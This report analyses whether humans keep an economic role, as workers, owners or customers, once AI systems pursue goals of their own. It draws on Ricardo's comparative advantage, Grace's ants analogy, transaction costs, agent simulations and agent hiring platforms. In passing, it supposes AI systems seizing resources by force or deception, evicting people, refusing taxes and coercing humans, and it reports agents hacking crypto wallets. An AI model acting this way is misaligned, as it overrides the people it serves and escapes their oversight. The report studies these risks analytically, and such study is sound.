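# Whether people stay economically relevant when AI systems pursue their own goals

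## The question and the terms it needs

This report is about whether people would still have a place in the economy, as workers, owners or customers, once AI systems can do most work and spend resources on their own goals. The question belongs to both economics and AI safety. Economists usually study AI as a tool that firms buy and people own. A smaller group of writers, in economics papers, blog essays and online forums, instead treats AI systems as participants in the economy that buy things and perhaps own property. Some of these writers expect people to keep a role, because even a much weaker producer can have something worth buying. Others expect human wages to fall below the cost of food, or expect AI systems to take what they need without paying.

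Suppose a group of AI systems is working to settle space. They build mines, power plants, chip factories and launch sites, and use the output to make more probes and settlements. They bear people no ill will, but they spend nothing on human welfare for its own sake, so a farmer's health matters to them only if the farmer grows something they need. Could people in such a world make a living by selling these systems something, renting them land, or trading with one another?

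Here, a system "wants" settlements if it steadily spends resources on bringing them about, whether or not it has feelings. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, points out that a machine can absorb resources without consciousness or a soul. An AI system has its own goals if it spends resources on ends that no person set for it or could readily change. Such a system could arise by mistake. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare a developer specifying a reward for an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Neither can foresee every case, so the system may pursue something the developer didn't intend. They also warn that researchers know little about whether current language models have stable preferences. The space settlers are hypothetical future systems.

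### How this differs from the usual question about automation

Most economic research on automation is about how wages change when machines take over tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model progress towards AI systems that can perform every task a person can, and find that wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to capital accumulation. Wages may rise for ever if there are always enough tasks too complex for the machines of the time, but otherwise they can fall sharply. Economists usually assume that, whatever happens to wages, people own the machines and spend the income from them.

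Suppose an automated factory clears 100 dollars a day. In the usual setting, a person owns it and spends the money on a larger flat, restaurant meals and piano lessons. The piano teacher has an income because the owner wants lessons. If AI systems that want to settle space own the factory instead, the 100 dollars goes on fuel, alloys and chips. Output may grow just as fast as before, or faster, but the piano teacher loses a pupil. In the usual setting, a government that worries about the teacher can tax the factory's owner, and any dispute is between people. In the other setting, it has to tax the AI systems, which may be able to refuse.

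Korinek describes the same difference in terms of how economists classify resources. Economists usually count a person's food as consumption and a machine's electricity as investment, which treats people as agents and machines as objects. He puts both in one category, resources that an entity absorbs to maintain, improve or multiply itself, and he allows either kind of entity to supply work and accumulate property. On his account, AI systems could gain control of resources within the law, because someone endowed them or because they are more productive and more patient than people. They could also gain control outside the law, by outwitting people or by force, so legal title would be useful to them but may not be necessary.

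The debate began largely outside universities, with online forum exchanges around 2010 over whether a far more capable AI would still gain from trading with humans. Sceptics replied that it might gain more by converting humans into something more productive, and that even asking a slow-thinking human for something could use more resources than it yielded. Scott Alexander's blog essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) described a possible economy in which companies run by algorithms end up supplying only one another. Korinek presented the subject to economists in 2018, in the slides for *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (AIAs are "artificially intelligent agents"), and then with a model in which people and machines can compete for the same scarce land or energy. In 2023 Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, asked why people do not trade with ants, and how much of the answer would apply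 to AI systems and people. Since 2024 much of the argument has concerned the work of David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist who showed that a party worse at producing everything can still gain from trade. Economists and AI-safety writers disagree over whether his theorem protects human incomes.

Economists who write about AI agents today often mean something less independent than the space settlers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define them as software that pursues goals "on behalf of human principals", which fairly describes the market in late 2026. Agents now shop and pay for their users, but Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports only about $20 million of agents' orders through the payment company Stripe's digital wallet from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. All payments through Stripe over the same shopping days of 2025 came to $40 billion. A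 draft bill in Delaware would go further and let a company run entirely by an AI system own property and sign contracts in its own name. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) notes that a person or another company would still have to supply its capital, and the legislature does not return until January 2027. Some agents have already escaped control in a cruder way. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, mentions agents hacking crypto wallets.

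### Worker, owner, customer, recipient of gifts

A person can have four roles in an economy. A worker sells time and effort, like a welder who mends pipes for the space settlers. An owner lets others use what she holds, such as the field under a launch pad. A customer buys things, which gives others a reason to make what people like. A recipient of gifts gets support from a relative, a charity, a state or the AI systems themselves, and supplies nothing in return.

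Economic relevance means having a role that others pay for or must take into account. Workers, owners and customers qualify because others lose something when they drop out. If the welder quits, the pipes leak until the settlers find a replacement, and if the owner withdraws the launch field, the launches stop. Someone who only receives gifts does not qualify, because the giver saves money when the gifts end.

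A customer is economically relevant in her own right when she spends wages or income from property. If she spends an allowance at a bakery, she is passing on the giver's purchasing power, and the baker loses the sale when the allowance ends. The other party to a trade need not be an AI system. A barber and a baker who sell to each other are relevant to each other even if no AI system has any use for haircuts or bread, provided they can hold on to the land and energy their trades use.

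Gifts can also become property. Alexander imagines governments and charities giving each citizen a few shares in the automated economy. A citizen who can sell those shares, or enforce a claim to their dividends, is an owner. Among the policies Korinek lists, a regular subsistence income is an allowance, while property rights reserved for people would make them owners. A legal entitlement to an allowance falls between the two, and its value depends on who has the power to repeal it.

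A person can be rich without being economically relevant, or relevant while poor. Suppose a woman living near the launch site gets 1,000 dollars a day from the AI systems because some leftover of their training makes them send it. She owns nothing they use and makes nothing they buy. If she moved away without a forwarding address, the money would go into probes and no launch would be delayed, so she is irrelevant. Her neighbour earns only 5 dollars a day clearing sand from the launch rails, but he is relevant because the cheapest machine for the job would cost the systems 10 dollars a day.

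### The economic vocabulary

*Opportunity cost* is what someone must give up to make one more unit of something. If an electrician spends six hours painting her hall when she could have been wiring for customers at 50 dollars an hour, the opportunity cost is 300 dollars. *Absolute advantage* means producing something with fewer resources than the other party needs. If her neighbour would take nine hours to paint the same hall, the electrician has the absolute advantage in painting. She is still better off hiring him if he does the job well enough and charges less than 300 dollars.

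*Gains from trade* are how much better off the two parties are, taken together, than they would be without the exchange. Suppose the neighbour would give up his Saturday for anything above 120 dollars. Then the two of them stand to gain 180 dollars in total (300 less 120), and the price only determines how they split it. At 200 dollars, she gains 100 and he gains 80.

*Transaction cost* is the cost of arranging, explaining, checking and enforcing an exchange. If the electrician spends one hour showing her neighbour the walls and inspecting his work, she loses 50 dollars of the gain. If they share no language and the explaining takes four hours, it costs her 200 dollars and the whole gain is gone, so she paints the hall herself, even though he is as willing to work as before.

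An *outside option* is what a party still has if it refuses to trade. The neighbour's outside option is a free Saturday, so he can turn down an offer of 100 dollars. If his rent were due on Monday and he could find no other work, he would probably accept.

*Upkeep* is the resources a person or machine needs to keep existing and working; for a person, the usual word is subsistence. A courier has to eat, and her van needs fuel and tyres, even when there are few parcels to deliver. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a summary of Korinek's framework, treats people and intelligent machines alike in this respect, since both use scarce resources to survive. Upkeep is easy to overlook when discussing gains from trade, but a job can leave someone better off than no job and still pay too little to buy food.

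A *fixed factor* is an input whose supply nobody can increase. A seaside resort can add ice-cream stalls but not seafront, so when business booms, the stallholders bid against one another and the rent goes up. Korinek gives land and energy as examples, and he sees the danger to humanity in the scarcity of such factors. People and machines can both multiply while competing for the same amount of land.

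### What a lasting role through trade requires

People who plan to live by selling labor or leasing land to AI systems need four conditions to hold at once. The conditions must also keep holding as the AI systems improve, which is harder because each cheaper machine lowers the most a buyer would pay a person for the same job. For example, a man who clears sand from launch rails saves the systems the 10 dollars a day that a machine would cost, and he gives up growing vegetables worth 2 dollars a day to do it.

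1. There are gains from trade. The day's work is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 2, so the exchange can make them 8 dollars better off together.

2. The AI systems want what people offer, net of transaction costs. If instructing him and checking the rails costs the systems 4 dollars a day, they will pay him at most 6. If it costs them 9, they could offer him no more than 1 dollar, and he would stay with his vegetables.

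3. The price covers upkeep. Suppose he needs 5 dollars a day for food, water and shelter and has no other income. Any wage between 5 and 6 dollars then keeps him alive and still pays the systems. If his upkeep rises to 7, both sides gain from each day that he works, and he starves anyway.

4. Trading beats taking. At a wage of 5 dollars the systems make 1 dollar a day from dealing with him, after the 4 they spend on instructing and checking. If solar panels on the plot where he lives would bring them 8 dollars a day, even after the cost of removing him, they do better to remove him. A court that could stop the eviction, or neighbours able to make it expensive, would change that sum.

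## Comparative advantage: why the weaker party can still gain from trade

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo illustrated comparative advantage with England trading cloth for Portuguese wine. The same arithmetic applies to people and AI systems.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 men working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal could make the same cloth with 90 men and the same wine with 80, so it has the absolute advantage in both. Portugal can still gain by buying from England.

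But suppose the two countries swap the cloth for the wine. England gets wine that would have taken 120 of its men to make, in exchange for cloth that took 100, so 20 men are free for other work. Portugal gets cloth that would have taken 90 men, in exchange for wine that took 80, which frees 10. Both countries still have as much cloth and wine as before.

The reason is their opportunity costs. England's 100 clothmakers could have made five-sixths of the wine instead. Portugal would need 90 men to make the cloth, and those 90 could have made all of the wine and an eighth more. England therefore gives up less wine to make the cloth than Portugal would, even though it uses more men. Economists call this *comparative advantage*: having the lower opportunity cost for a good, however much labour it takes. England has it in cloth and Portugal in wine. Neither country can have it in both, because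 the country that gives up less wine for each unit of cloth must give up more cloth for each unit of wine.

Historians of economics disagree about what Ricardo meant by these numbers. Textbooks long treated them as the labour needed to produce one unit of each good. Morales Meoqui (2023) accepts a newer reading, that they are the number of men needed to produce the particular amounts the countries trade. He also argues that Ricardo only wanted to show that labour doesn't set prices between countries as it does within one, and that he proposed no new law of specialisation. If so, economists have credited Ricardo with a theorem he didn't state for most of two centuries. The arithmetic works on either reading, though, and the debate about AI relies only on the arithmetic.

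### A hamburger and a cat video

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on an online forum, describes a person and an AI system who both want hamburgers and cat videos. The person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. The AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Energy is the only input.

The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a video. The AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, which makes it 2,000 times as efficient as the person at hamburgers and 500 times as efficient at videos. To make a video, the person gives up one hamburger and the AI system gives up four, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos and the AI system has it in hamburgers.

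Let the price of a video be *p* hamburgers. With 10,000 joules, the person can either cook one hamburger or make a video and sell it for *p* hamburgers, so she gains from trade if *p* is more than 1. The AI system can either make a video for 20 joules or spend 5*p* joules making *p* hamburgers and trade them for a video, so it gains if 5*p* is less than 20, which means *p* is less than 4. Any price between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off.

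At a price of two hamburgers per video, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules. Cooking them would have taken 20,000, so she saves enough energy to make one more. The AI system gets its video for 10 joules instead of 20, and the 10 joules it saves would make two more hamburgers. Together they gain three hamburgers for each video they trade. At a price of *p* hamburgers per video, the person gains *p* − 1 of these and the AI system gains 4 − *p*.

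| Price of a video, in hamburgers | Person's gain | AI system's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose the person has 100,000 joules a day. Without trade, she can make five hamburgers and five videos. If she instead makes ten videos and sells five of them for two hamburgers each, she ends up with ten hamburgers and five videos. The AI system saves 50 joules by buying the videos. If it also has 100,000 joules a day, that is 0.05% of its budget, so it would lose almost nothing if she stopped trading.

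### When there is nothing to gain

The same reasoning works for any two goods. Suppose the person uses *a* joules to make a hamburger and *b* to make a video, while the AI system uses *A* and *B*. The person gives up *b*/*a* hamburgers for each video, and the AI system gives up *B*/*A*. If these ratios differ and each party wants what the other would sell, both can gain by trading at any exchange rate between the two ratios.

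The AI system's overall efficiency doesn't affect that range of prices. If it became a thousand times more efficient at making both goods, it would need 0.005 joules for a hamburger and 0.02 for a video. It would still give up four hamburgers to make each video, and the person could still get up to four hamburgers for one of hers.

If the ratios are equal, neither side can gain from trade. Suppose the AI system gets better at making videos until one takes 5 joules, the same as a hamburger. It then gives up one hamburger per video, exactly as the person does. She won't sell a video for less than one hamburger, and the AI system won't give more than one. If it improves further and needs only 2 joules per video, trade can resume in the opposite direction. The AI system now gives up two and a half videos for each hamburger it makes, while the person gives up only one, so both can gain if she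 sells it hamburgers.

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that AI would be a perfect substitute for human labour only if the exchange rate between the two were the same in every task. An AI system that could do the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. It would be a strange coincidence, he argues, for the same ratio to hold across thousands of different jobs. If the system were worth 1,000 engineers but only two economists, people would have a comparative advantage in economics. He notes that even people with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

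The person also gains little from trade when the ratios are only nearly equal. If the AI system needed 5.5 joules for a video, it would trade at most 1.1 hamburgers for one, and the person would gain at most a tenth of a hamburger. Tabarrok thinks something close to this happened to horses. Engines were about 100 times better at nearly everything horses did, so there was hardly any work in which horses had a comparative advantage.

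### The case that people would keep their jobs

Several writers think comparative advantage could keep most people in work even after AI surpasses them at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But he argues that compute will always be limited, so an AI system that does one job leaves another undone, while human work uses no compute.

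In his example, a gigaflop of compute (a billion operations per second) produces 1,000 dollars of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment. A human doctor produces 200 dollars in the same hour. The gigaflop could produce 2,000 dollars if it ran an AI electrical engineer instead. If the AI system does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is 2,200 dollars. If the AI system sees the patient, the total is 1,000 dollars plus whatever the human produces in another job, which would have to be 1,200 dollars to match. So the patient sees the human doctor, even though the AI doctor produces five times as much value per appointment.

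Some of Smith's readers replied that compute will become so cheap that none of this matters. He answers that no amount of compute would be enough, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the value of AI's best uses goes up. He suggests that if average income reached $10 million a year, rich people would pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment without hesitation.

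This answer is less convincing than the example, because the opportunity cost of a gigaflop depends on its best remaining use. Once every engineering job worth 2,000 dollars has its gigaflop, the next one goes to something less valuable. Suppose the price of a gigaflop falls to 500 dollars. An AI appointment worth 1,000 dollars then leaves the patient 500 dollars ahead, while a human appointment worth 200 dollars would leave the patient only 200 dollars ahead even if it were free. The doctor would have to look for other work. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might pay very little. Smith may be right that demand will keep up with the supply of compute, but that is a forecast and doesn't follow from Ricardo's argument.

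An essay on the economics site Econlib gives a physical reason to expect compute to stay scarce. Neighbouring transistor gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and a gate can't be smaller than a carbon atom, about 0.34 nanometres. On that basis, chips could become only about 140 times denser. By comparison, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. But a limit on density doesn't limit how many chips companies build or how efficiently software uses them, so compute could keep getting cheaper long after chips stop shrinking. The essay also argues that cheaper compute creates new uses for it, which matches Smith's forecast about demand.

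Labour economists get a similar result from models that divide the economy into tasks. In these models, productivity, wages and the cost of machines determine which tasks go to machines and which to people. Machines don't end up with every task, even if they are better at all of them, because leaving people idle would waste what they could have produced. This is sometimes called a "general equilibrium limit" on automation, because it appears once wages and prices have adjusted. The mathematics is the same as in trade models with two countries and a long range of goods. The models allow many outcomes, including one in which people are left with a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall towards zero.

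*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok, 2025) draws another argument from history. It uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do any task people now do. Tabarrok writes that over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport and communications have exposed each worker to competition from tens or hundreds of millions more people. Many of these rivals were better than less able workers at every conceivable job, yet the less able workers' incomes still rose a great deal. He credits comparative advantage. A brilliant person who teaches at a university can't work on an assembly line at the same time, so the factory hires someone else. AI systems would also have limits, and he expects them to specialise and trade with people for the same reason.

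Four weeks later, in *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok partly withdrew this explanation. He now thought incomes had risen mainly because technology and the stock of capital had grown faster than the number of workers, with comparative advantage playing a smaller part. That makes the history much weaker evidence about trade with a far more capable party. The new rivals were also human beings, who take about two decades to raise and need as much food as anyone else, whereas AI systems can be copied in moments wherever there is compute to run them.

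Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built a website where visitors can try out the theorem by dividing the work of an imaginary economy between ten people and ten AI systems. Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI*, a critical post about the site, reports that in the best arrangement people make artisan furniture and other crafts and give therapy to one another. Lermen objects that these would be worth nothing to an AI system. He also asks why there would be only ten AI systems when companies could keep adding more.

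### The optimists' own caveats

Critics sometimes overstate what these writers claim. Krier told Lermen that he doesn't believe comparative advantage alone will make AI development go well. Tabarrok calls his argument plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical deduction. He writes that specialising alongside AI systems would let people produce more, but that the price of what they produce could fall faster than their output rises. He worries most about a future with fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence, which could replace people in many jobs without making the economy much richer.

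When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he stressed that he had said good jobs for everyone were possible, not guaranteed. His argument needs a constraint that applies to AI systems and not to people. Compute is one, but energy isn't, since people need it too. If energy were the only limit on compute, it could be profitable to let people starve and run more AI. He compares this with what happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but the city land and human effort they required had become more valuable elsewhere. He expects governments to prevent the same thing from happening to people, and in the repost he recommends laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. He also points out that chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little.

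Smith assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits, and one of his worries is that AI systems might demand ownership. Tabarrok also assumes human owners, and he thinks they will spend their gains on things other people make. This assumption fails if AI systems own their factories and want to settle space. Their compute would still be limited, so they would have a reason to hand some work to people. But Smith's human doctor would lose her rich patients, just as the piano teacher lost a pupil when AI systems owned the factory.

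### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

Ricardo showed that each party does at least as well by trading as it would alone, and both can do better if their opportunity costs differ. This result depends on four assumptions, any of which could fail when people trade with AI systems.

The argument for comparative advantage assumes, among other things, that each party's resources are fixed. Ricardo knew his argument depended heavily on this. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and made both the wine and the cloth there. With his numbers, the cloth would then take 90 men instead of 100. He thought this wouldn't happen because owners were nervous about sending capital abroad and most people dislike leaving home.

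Energy, by contrast, can be transferred to the AI system. With the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one video, the AI system could make 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers. If she owns that energy and can sell it, she should do so instead of making videos, since even half of the 2,000 hamburgers would give her 1,000, while a video earns her two. If someone else owns the energy, the AI system can outbid her for it, and she can make neither hamburgers nor videos. Either way, she stops working. Comparative advantage shows what she should make with her energy, assuming she keeps it and uses it herself.

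The theorem also assumes that each party can refuse to trade. The person won't accept less than one hamburger for a video because she can always cook for herself. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that Ricardo compares trading with being left alone, which doesn't rule out that one party could gain even more by killing the other and taking what it has.

Exchange must also be free of transaction costs, and this matters more as the AI system improves. At a price of two hamburgers, it saves 10 joules on each video. If it became a thousand times more efficient at producing both goods, it would save only 0.01 joules, and almost any transaction cost would outweigh that saving.

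Finally, the argument assumes that both parties survive whether or not they trade, so it leaves out what a person needs to stay alive. Suppose she needs twelve hamburgers a day and has 100,000 joules to work with, enough to make ten videos or cook ten hamburgers. If the AI system gives her two hamburgers per video, she can get twenty, which is more than she needs. Then the AI system gets better at making videos and needs only 5.5 joules for each, so it will give no more than 1.1 hamburgers for one. Her ten videos now bring in eleven hamburgers at most. She still gains from trade, because she could cook only ten herself, but she doesn't get enough to survive.

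In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) asked Korinek whether comparative advantage means machines will never replace human labour. Korinek replied that the theory shows how two parties who value each other's products can both benefit from exchange, but doesn't predict that the terms will be good enough for either to make a living. The Econlib essay, though optimistic, makes a similar concession about how the gains are divided. It cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the compute that could replace the worker.

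## What AI systems with their own goals would buy from people

Ricardo's argument applies only if the buyer wants what the seller makes. In the example with hamburgers and cat videos, the AI system happened to want videos. A system that wants only settlements in space wouldn't give even a thousandth of a joule for a video, so the person's comparative advantage in making them would earn her nothing. She would need to sell something that helps create the settlements, and it would have to be worth the effort of dealing with her.

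### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) considered what ants could sell. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry adhesive to a crack, dig a tunnel for a pipe without anyone tearing up the garden, and check inside walls for smoke. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Ants could also offer to leave a house, which would save the owner the effort of killing them.

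Grace argues that a person could get almost none of this by force, because most of what ants could offer is work, and there is nothing to steal until they do it. Someone who attacks an ant colony ends up with dead ants, some soil and a few crumbs, and still has a dirty pipe. She thinks people who ask why anyone would negotiate when they could steal are picturing trade as a swap of existing objects.

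She then estimates the price of the ants' work from what they eat. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She rounds this up to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat. She estimates how much a colony can carry from how fast meat ants strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), they carry off about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams, so a colony could sweep the cafeteria for about $5 a day, while a person charges around $35 an hour for light cleaning. Sweeping is also one of the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage over people.

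On these figures both sides would gain, and the ants could live well on what they earned. Grace thinks this trade never happens because nobody can tell the ants what to do, or that they would get sugar for doing it. Ants may also lack the concepts needed to trade, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. But very little communication would be enough. If a householder could tell a colony that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, both would be better off.

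AI systems can talk to people, so they don't face the communication barrier that stops people from trading with ants. Grace argues that a far more advanced system could trade with people even if it had thoughts no person could follow, because a buyer and a seller don't need to share all their concepts. For example, being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would already achieve a lot.

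She thinks people might keep some niche uses for a while, even after AI systems become very powerful, but she doesn't conclude that people will always have something to sell. People may at some point be unable to do anything that AI systems can't, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. She wonders whether AI systems, which could probably work out how to talk to ants, would want to trade with them for longer than with people.

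### What her readers objected to

Several commenters on the post thought Grace had attributed too much to language. A colony that understood the offer of honey might leave the house but return within a week, because ants can't reason about next week. People can already communicate with ants in a limited way, and mostly do so to trick them into eating poison. On this view, ants fail to communicate because they can't think flexibly enough to be useful, and people could fall short of AI systems in the same way. The objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. One commenter could imagine trading sugar for wood with clever ants, but not employing them in an organisation, where they would have to attend meetings and work out what everyone else wanted from a project.

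Other commenters pointed to animals that people do communicate with. A dog will work for a biscuit, but people also decide which dogs breed, which is how they turned wolves into dogs. Beekeepers breed their queens, calm the hives with smoke, and replace the honey with cheap syrup. Another commenter mentioned slaves, who could talk to their owners. So communication makes trade possible, but a buyer with enough power may still prefer to breed or coerce the seller.

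Another commenter granted that AI systems could talk to people and that people would keep their side of a bargain, but argued that an AI system would build a machine instead if the machine could do the same job with fewer resources. The commenter's example was people pedalling generators. A fit adult can keep up about 100 watts, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour shift, and eats food containing roughly 3 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. An AI system would get more electricity by burning the food in a power station. The argument holds if the system controls the food, but if the cyclist owns it and would eat it anyway, the system gives up only her wage and the effort of dealing with her.

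### The cost of asking, waiting, checking and correcting

Hiring a person can involve large costs beyond the wage, because the AI system also has to explain the job, wait while she does it, check the result and correct her mistakes. It will hire her only if the total cost is lower than that of the cheapest alternative.

Suppose the space settlers need a fuel valve inspected at a launch site. (The figures are invented.) A robot would do it for 400 dollars, and a technician charges 60. Explaining the job to her costs 20 dollars, and checking her report costs 40. She takes four hours longer than the robot, and each hour of delay costs 50 dollars if a rocket is on the pad. She makes a mistake in one inspection out of ten, and each mistake costs 1,500 dollars to fix, an average of 150 per inspection.

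| Cost to the AI system, in dollars (invented) | Rocket waiting | No hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 60 | 60 |
| Asking | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting | 200 | 0 |
| Checking | 40 | 40 |
| Correcting | 150 | 150 |
| **Technician, in total** | **470** | **270** |
| **Robot** | **400** | **400** |

When the rocket is waiting, the system sends the robot. The technician can't get the job by charging less, because she would cost the system 410 dollars even if she worked for nothing. When there is no hurry, hiring her saves the system 130 dollars, and she could charge up to 190 dollars before the robot became cheaper.

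If a better robot does the job for 200 dollars, the technician also loses the unhurried inspections, even though she is as good at inspecting valves as she was before. Accepting a lower wage can't save her the work, because asking her, checking her work and correcting it cost 210 dollars before she is paid.

Some of these costs would probably grow as AI systems improve. A system that plans in seconds may have to leave many other steps unfinished while it waits for a person to answer. Distrust could matter even more. One of Grace's commenters suggested that if 1% of people decided to smash the robots instead of helping, hiring people might not be worth it. In the valve example, a 1% chance of sabotage that costs 20,000 dollars would add an average of 200 dollars to each inspection, enough to make even the original robot cheaper than the technician for the unhurried job.

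Other costs could fall, because an AI system can write instructions in any language for next to nothing and reuse them for thousands of similar jobs. That favours work that is repetitive, easy to check and not urgent. Even so, supervision takes effort that the supervisor could use elsewhere. Another commenter said he wasn't supervising ten master's students, and wouldn't do so even if they were all smarter than he was.

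### What the space settlers might buy

AI systems would most likely buy manual work first. Software can design a mine long before it has robots to dig one, so almost any goal that requires mines, factories or launch sites is a reason to hire welders and electricians. This demand would last until robots could do the work for less than the wage plus the cost of dealing with people, and it would probably end one job at a time. The AI systems also have a motive to speed up this change, and some of the people they hire, such as electricians wiring a robot factory, would be helping to build their own replacements. Away from Earth, the demand might never start, because a person on an asteroid needs air, water and shielding that a robot doesn't.

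People can also offer legal standing, whatever their skills. A system that can't own land or sign a lease needs somebody who can. It will pay for this only if courts and officials can stop an unlicensed launch, and if obeying them costs less than getting around them. The demand ends when a legislature lets AI systems sign for themselves or nobody can enforce the rules any longer. Until then, signing may not pay much. A signature takes a minute and hundreds of millions of adults could supply one, so they would bid the price down to little more than compensation for the risk of being sued. A state could charge far more for a launch licence, since nobody else can issue it.

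The settlers might also pay to learn about human minds, such as how voters would react to a new spaceport or what would win over a hostile mayor. Opinions change, so they would need fresh answers for as long as people could help or obstruct them. But this demand depends on people already having power over something the settlers care about, and it would fade if people lost that power. Knowledge is also easy to copy, and after ten thousand recorded interviews, one more person explaining how humans think would add little. A system that valued knowledge for its own sake, rather than for settling space, might go on studying people for much longer.

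### Things people value because a person made them

People value some goods less when a machine makes them. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas calls the part of the economy that supplies such goods the relational sector. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, live performers and bespoke tailors. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Another term for such tastes is "preference limits" on automation. People still watch humans play chess, for example, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

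Imas expects this sector to grow because AI makes people richer by lowering the price of ordinary goods, and richer people spend more of their money on things whose value depends on the person who provides them. He cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over three quarters of past shifts in spending between farming, manufacturing and services, and changes in relative prices for the rest. He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made the work, but by only 21% if AI had generated it. Imas thinks buyers see anything made with AI as something that could always be reproduced.

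The economist Philip Trammell objected in a comment under the essay. The rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost none of their income on performers. He thinks this is because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI would speed up such inventions, so cheaper goods and higher incomes may not be enough to keep spending on human work high. Imas accepts that labour's share of total income may fall, and claims only that relational work would remain a substantial part of the economy in rich countries.

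Both discuss people's spending. The buyer in Imas's argument is someone whose income goes further because AI has made goods cheap, and who enjoys having what others can't. A print is worth nothing to AI systems that want settlements, whether one copy exists or a thousand. If these systems own the factories, painters and performers are left with whatever other people can still afford to spend.

An AI system could conceivably share the taste for things made by people, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. No advance in robotics would end this demand, since a robot's copy wouldn't count. How much bargaining power people had would depend on what exactly the system liked. One of Grace's commenters described a range from a woven shawl, through a performed monologue and reality television, to a zoo. A weaver has a customer and can withhold her shawls, while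 people in a zoo would be closer to recipients of gifts, and the AI system would decide how many of them to keep.

### Exchange among AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents will exchange things without being told to. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, set up 24 small simulated worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out when it reached zero. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also send messages, hold elections and give energy to one another.

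In a separate trial world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers, although they made none in two of these worlds. The transfers averaged about 1.6 units, or half a day's upkeep. Of the 86, 32 let an agent meet a daily charge that it otherwise couldn't have met. Some were loans, which the borrower repaid within a day.

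Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds that still displayed energy but where running out had no consequences. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for the puzzles and sometimes traded votes for access to them. Deleting the instruction to survive made little difference as long as agents still dropped out when their energy reached zero.

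This is some evidence that AI agents will trade when scarcity limits what they can do next, although the comparison relies on only one world without puzzles. It is much weaker evidence that they would buy from people. The agents in each world started out equal, whereas a person might be a thousand times slower than they are and would need housing. A person would have had something to offer them only if she could solve the puzzles, spare energy or vote.

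### AI agents that hire people

AI agents began hiring people in 2026. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets agents advertise tasks for people to do. By the platform's count, more than 776,000 people signed up, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found only 303 listings on 20 February, with a median pay of $25 per worker. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter described earning nothing in two days on the site.

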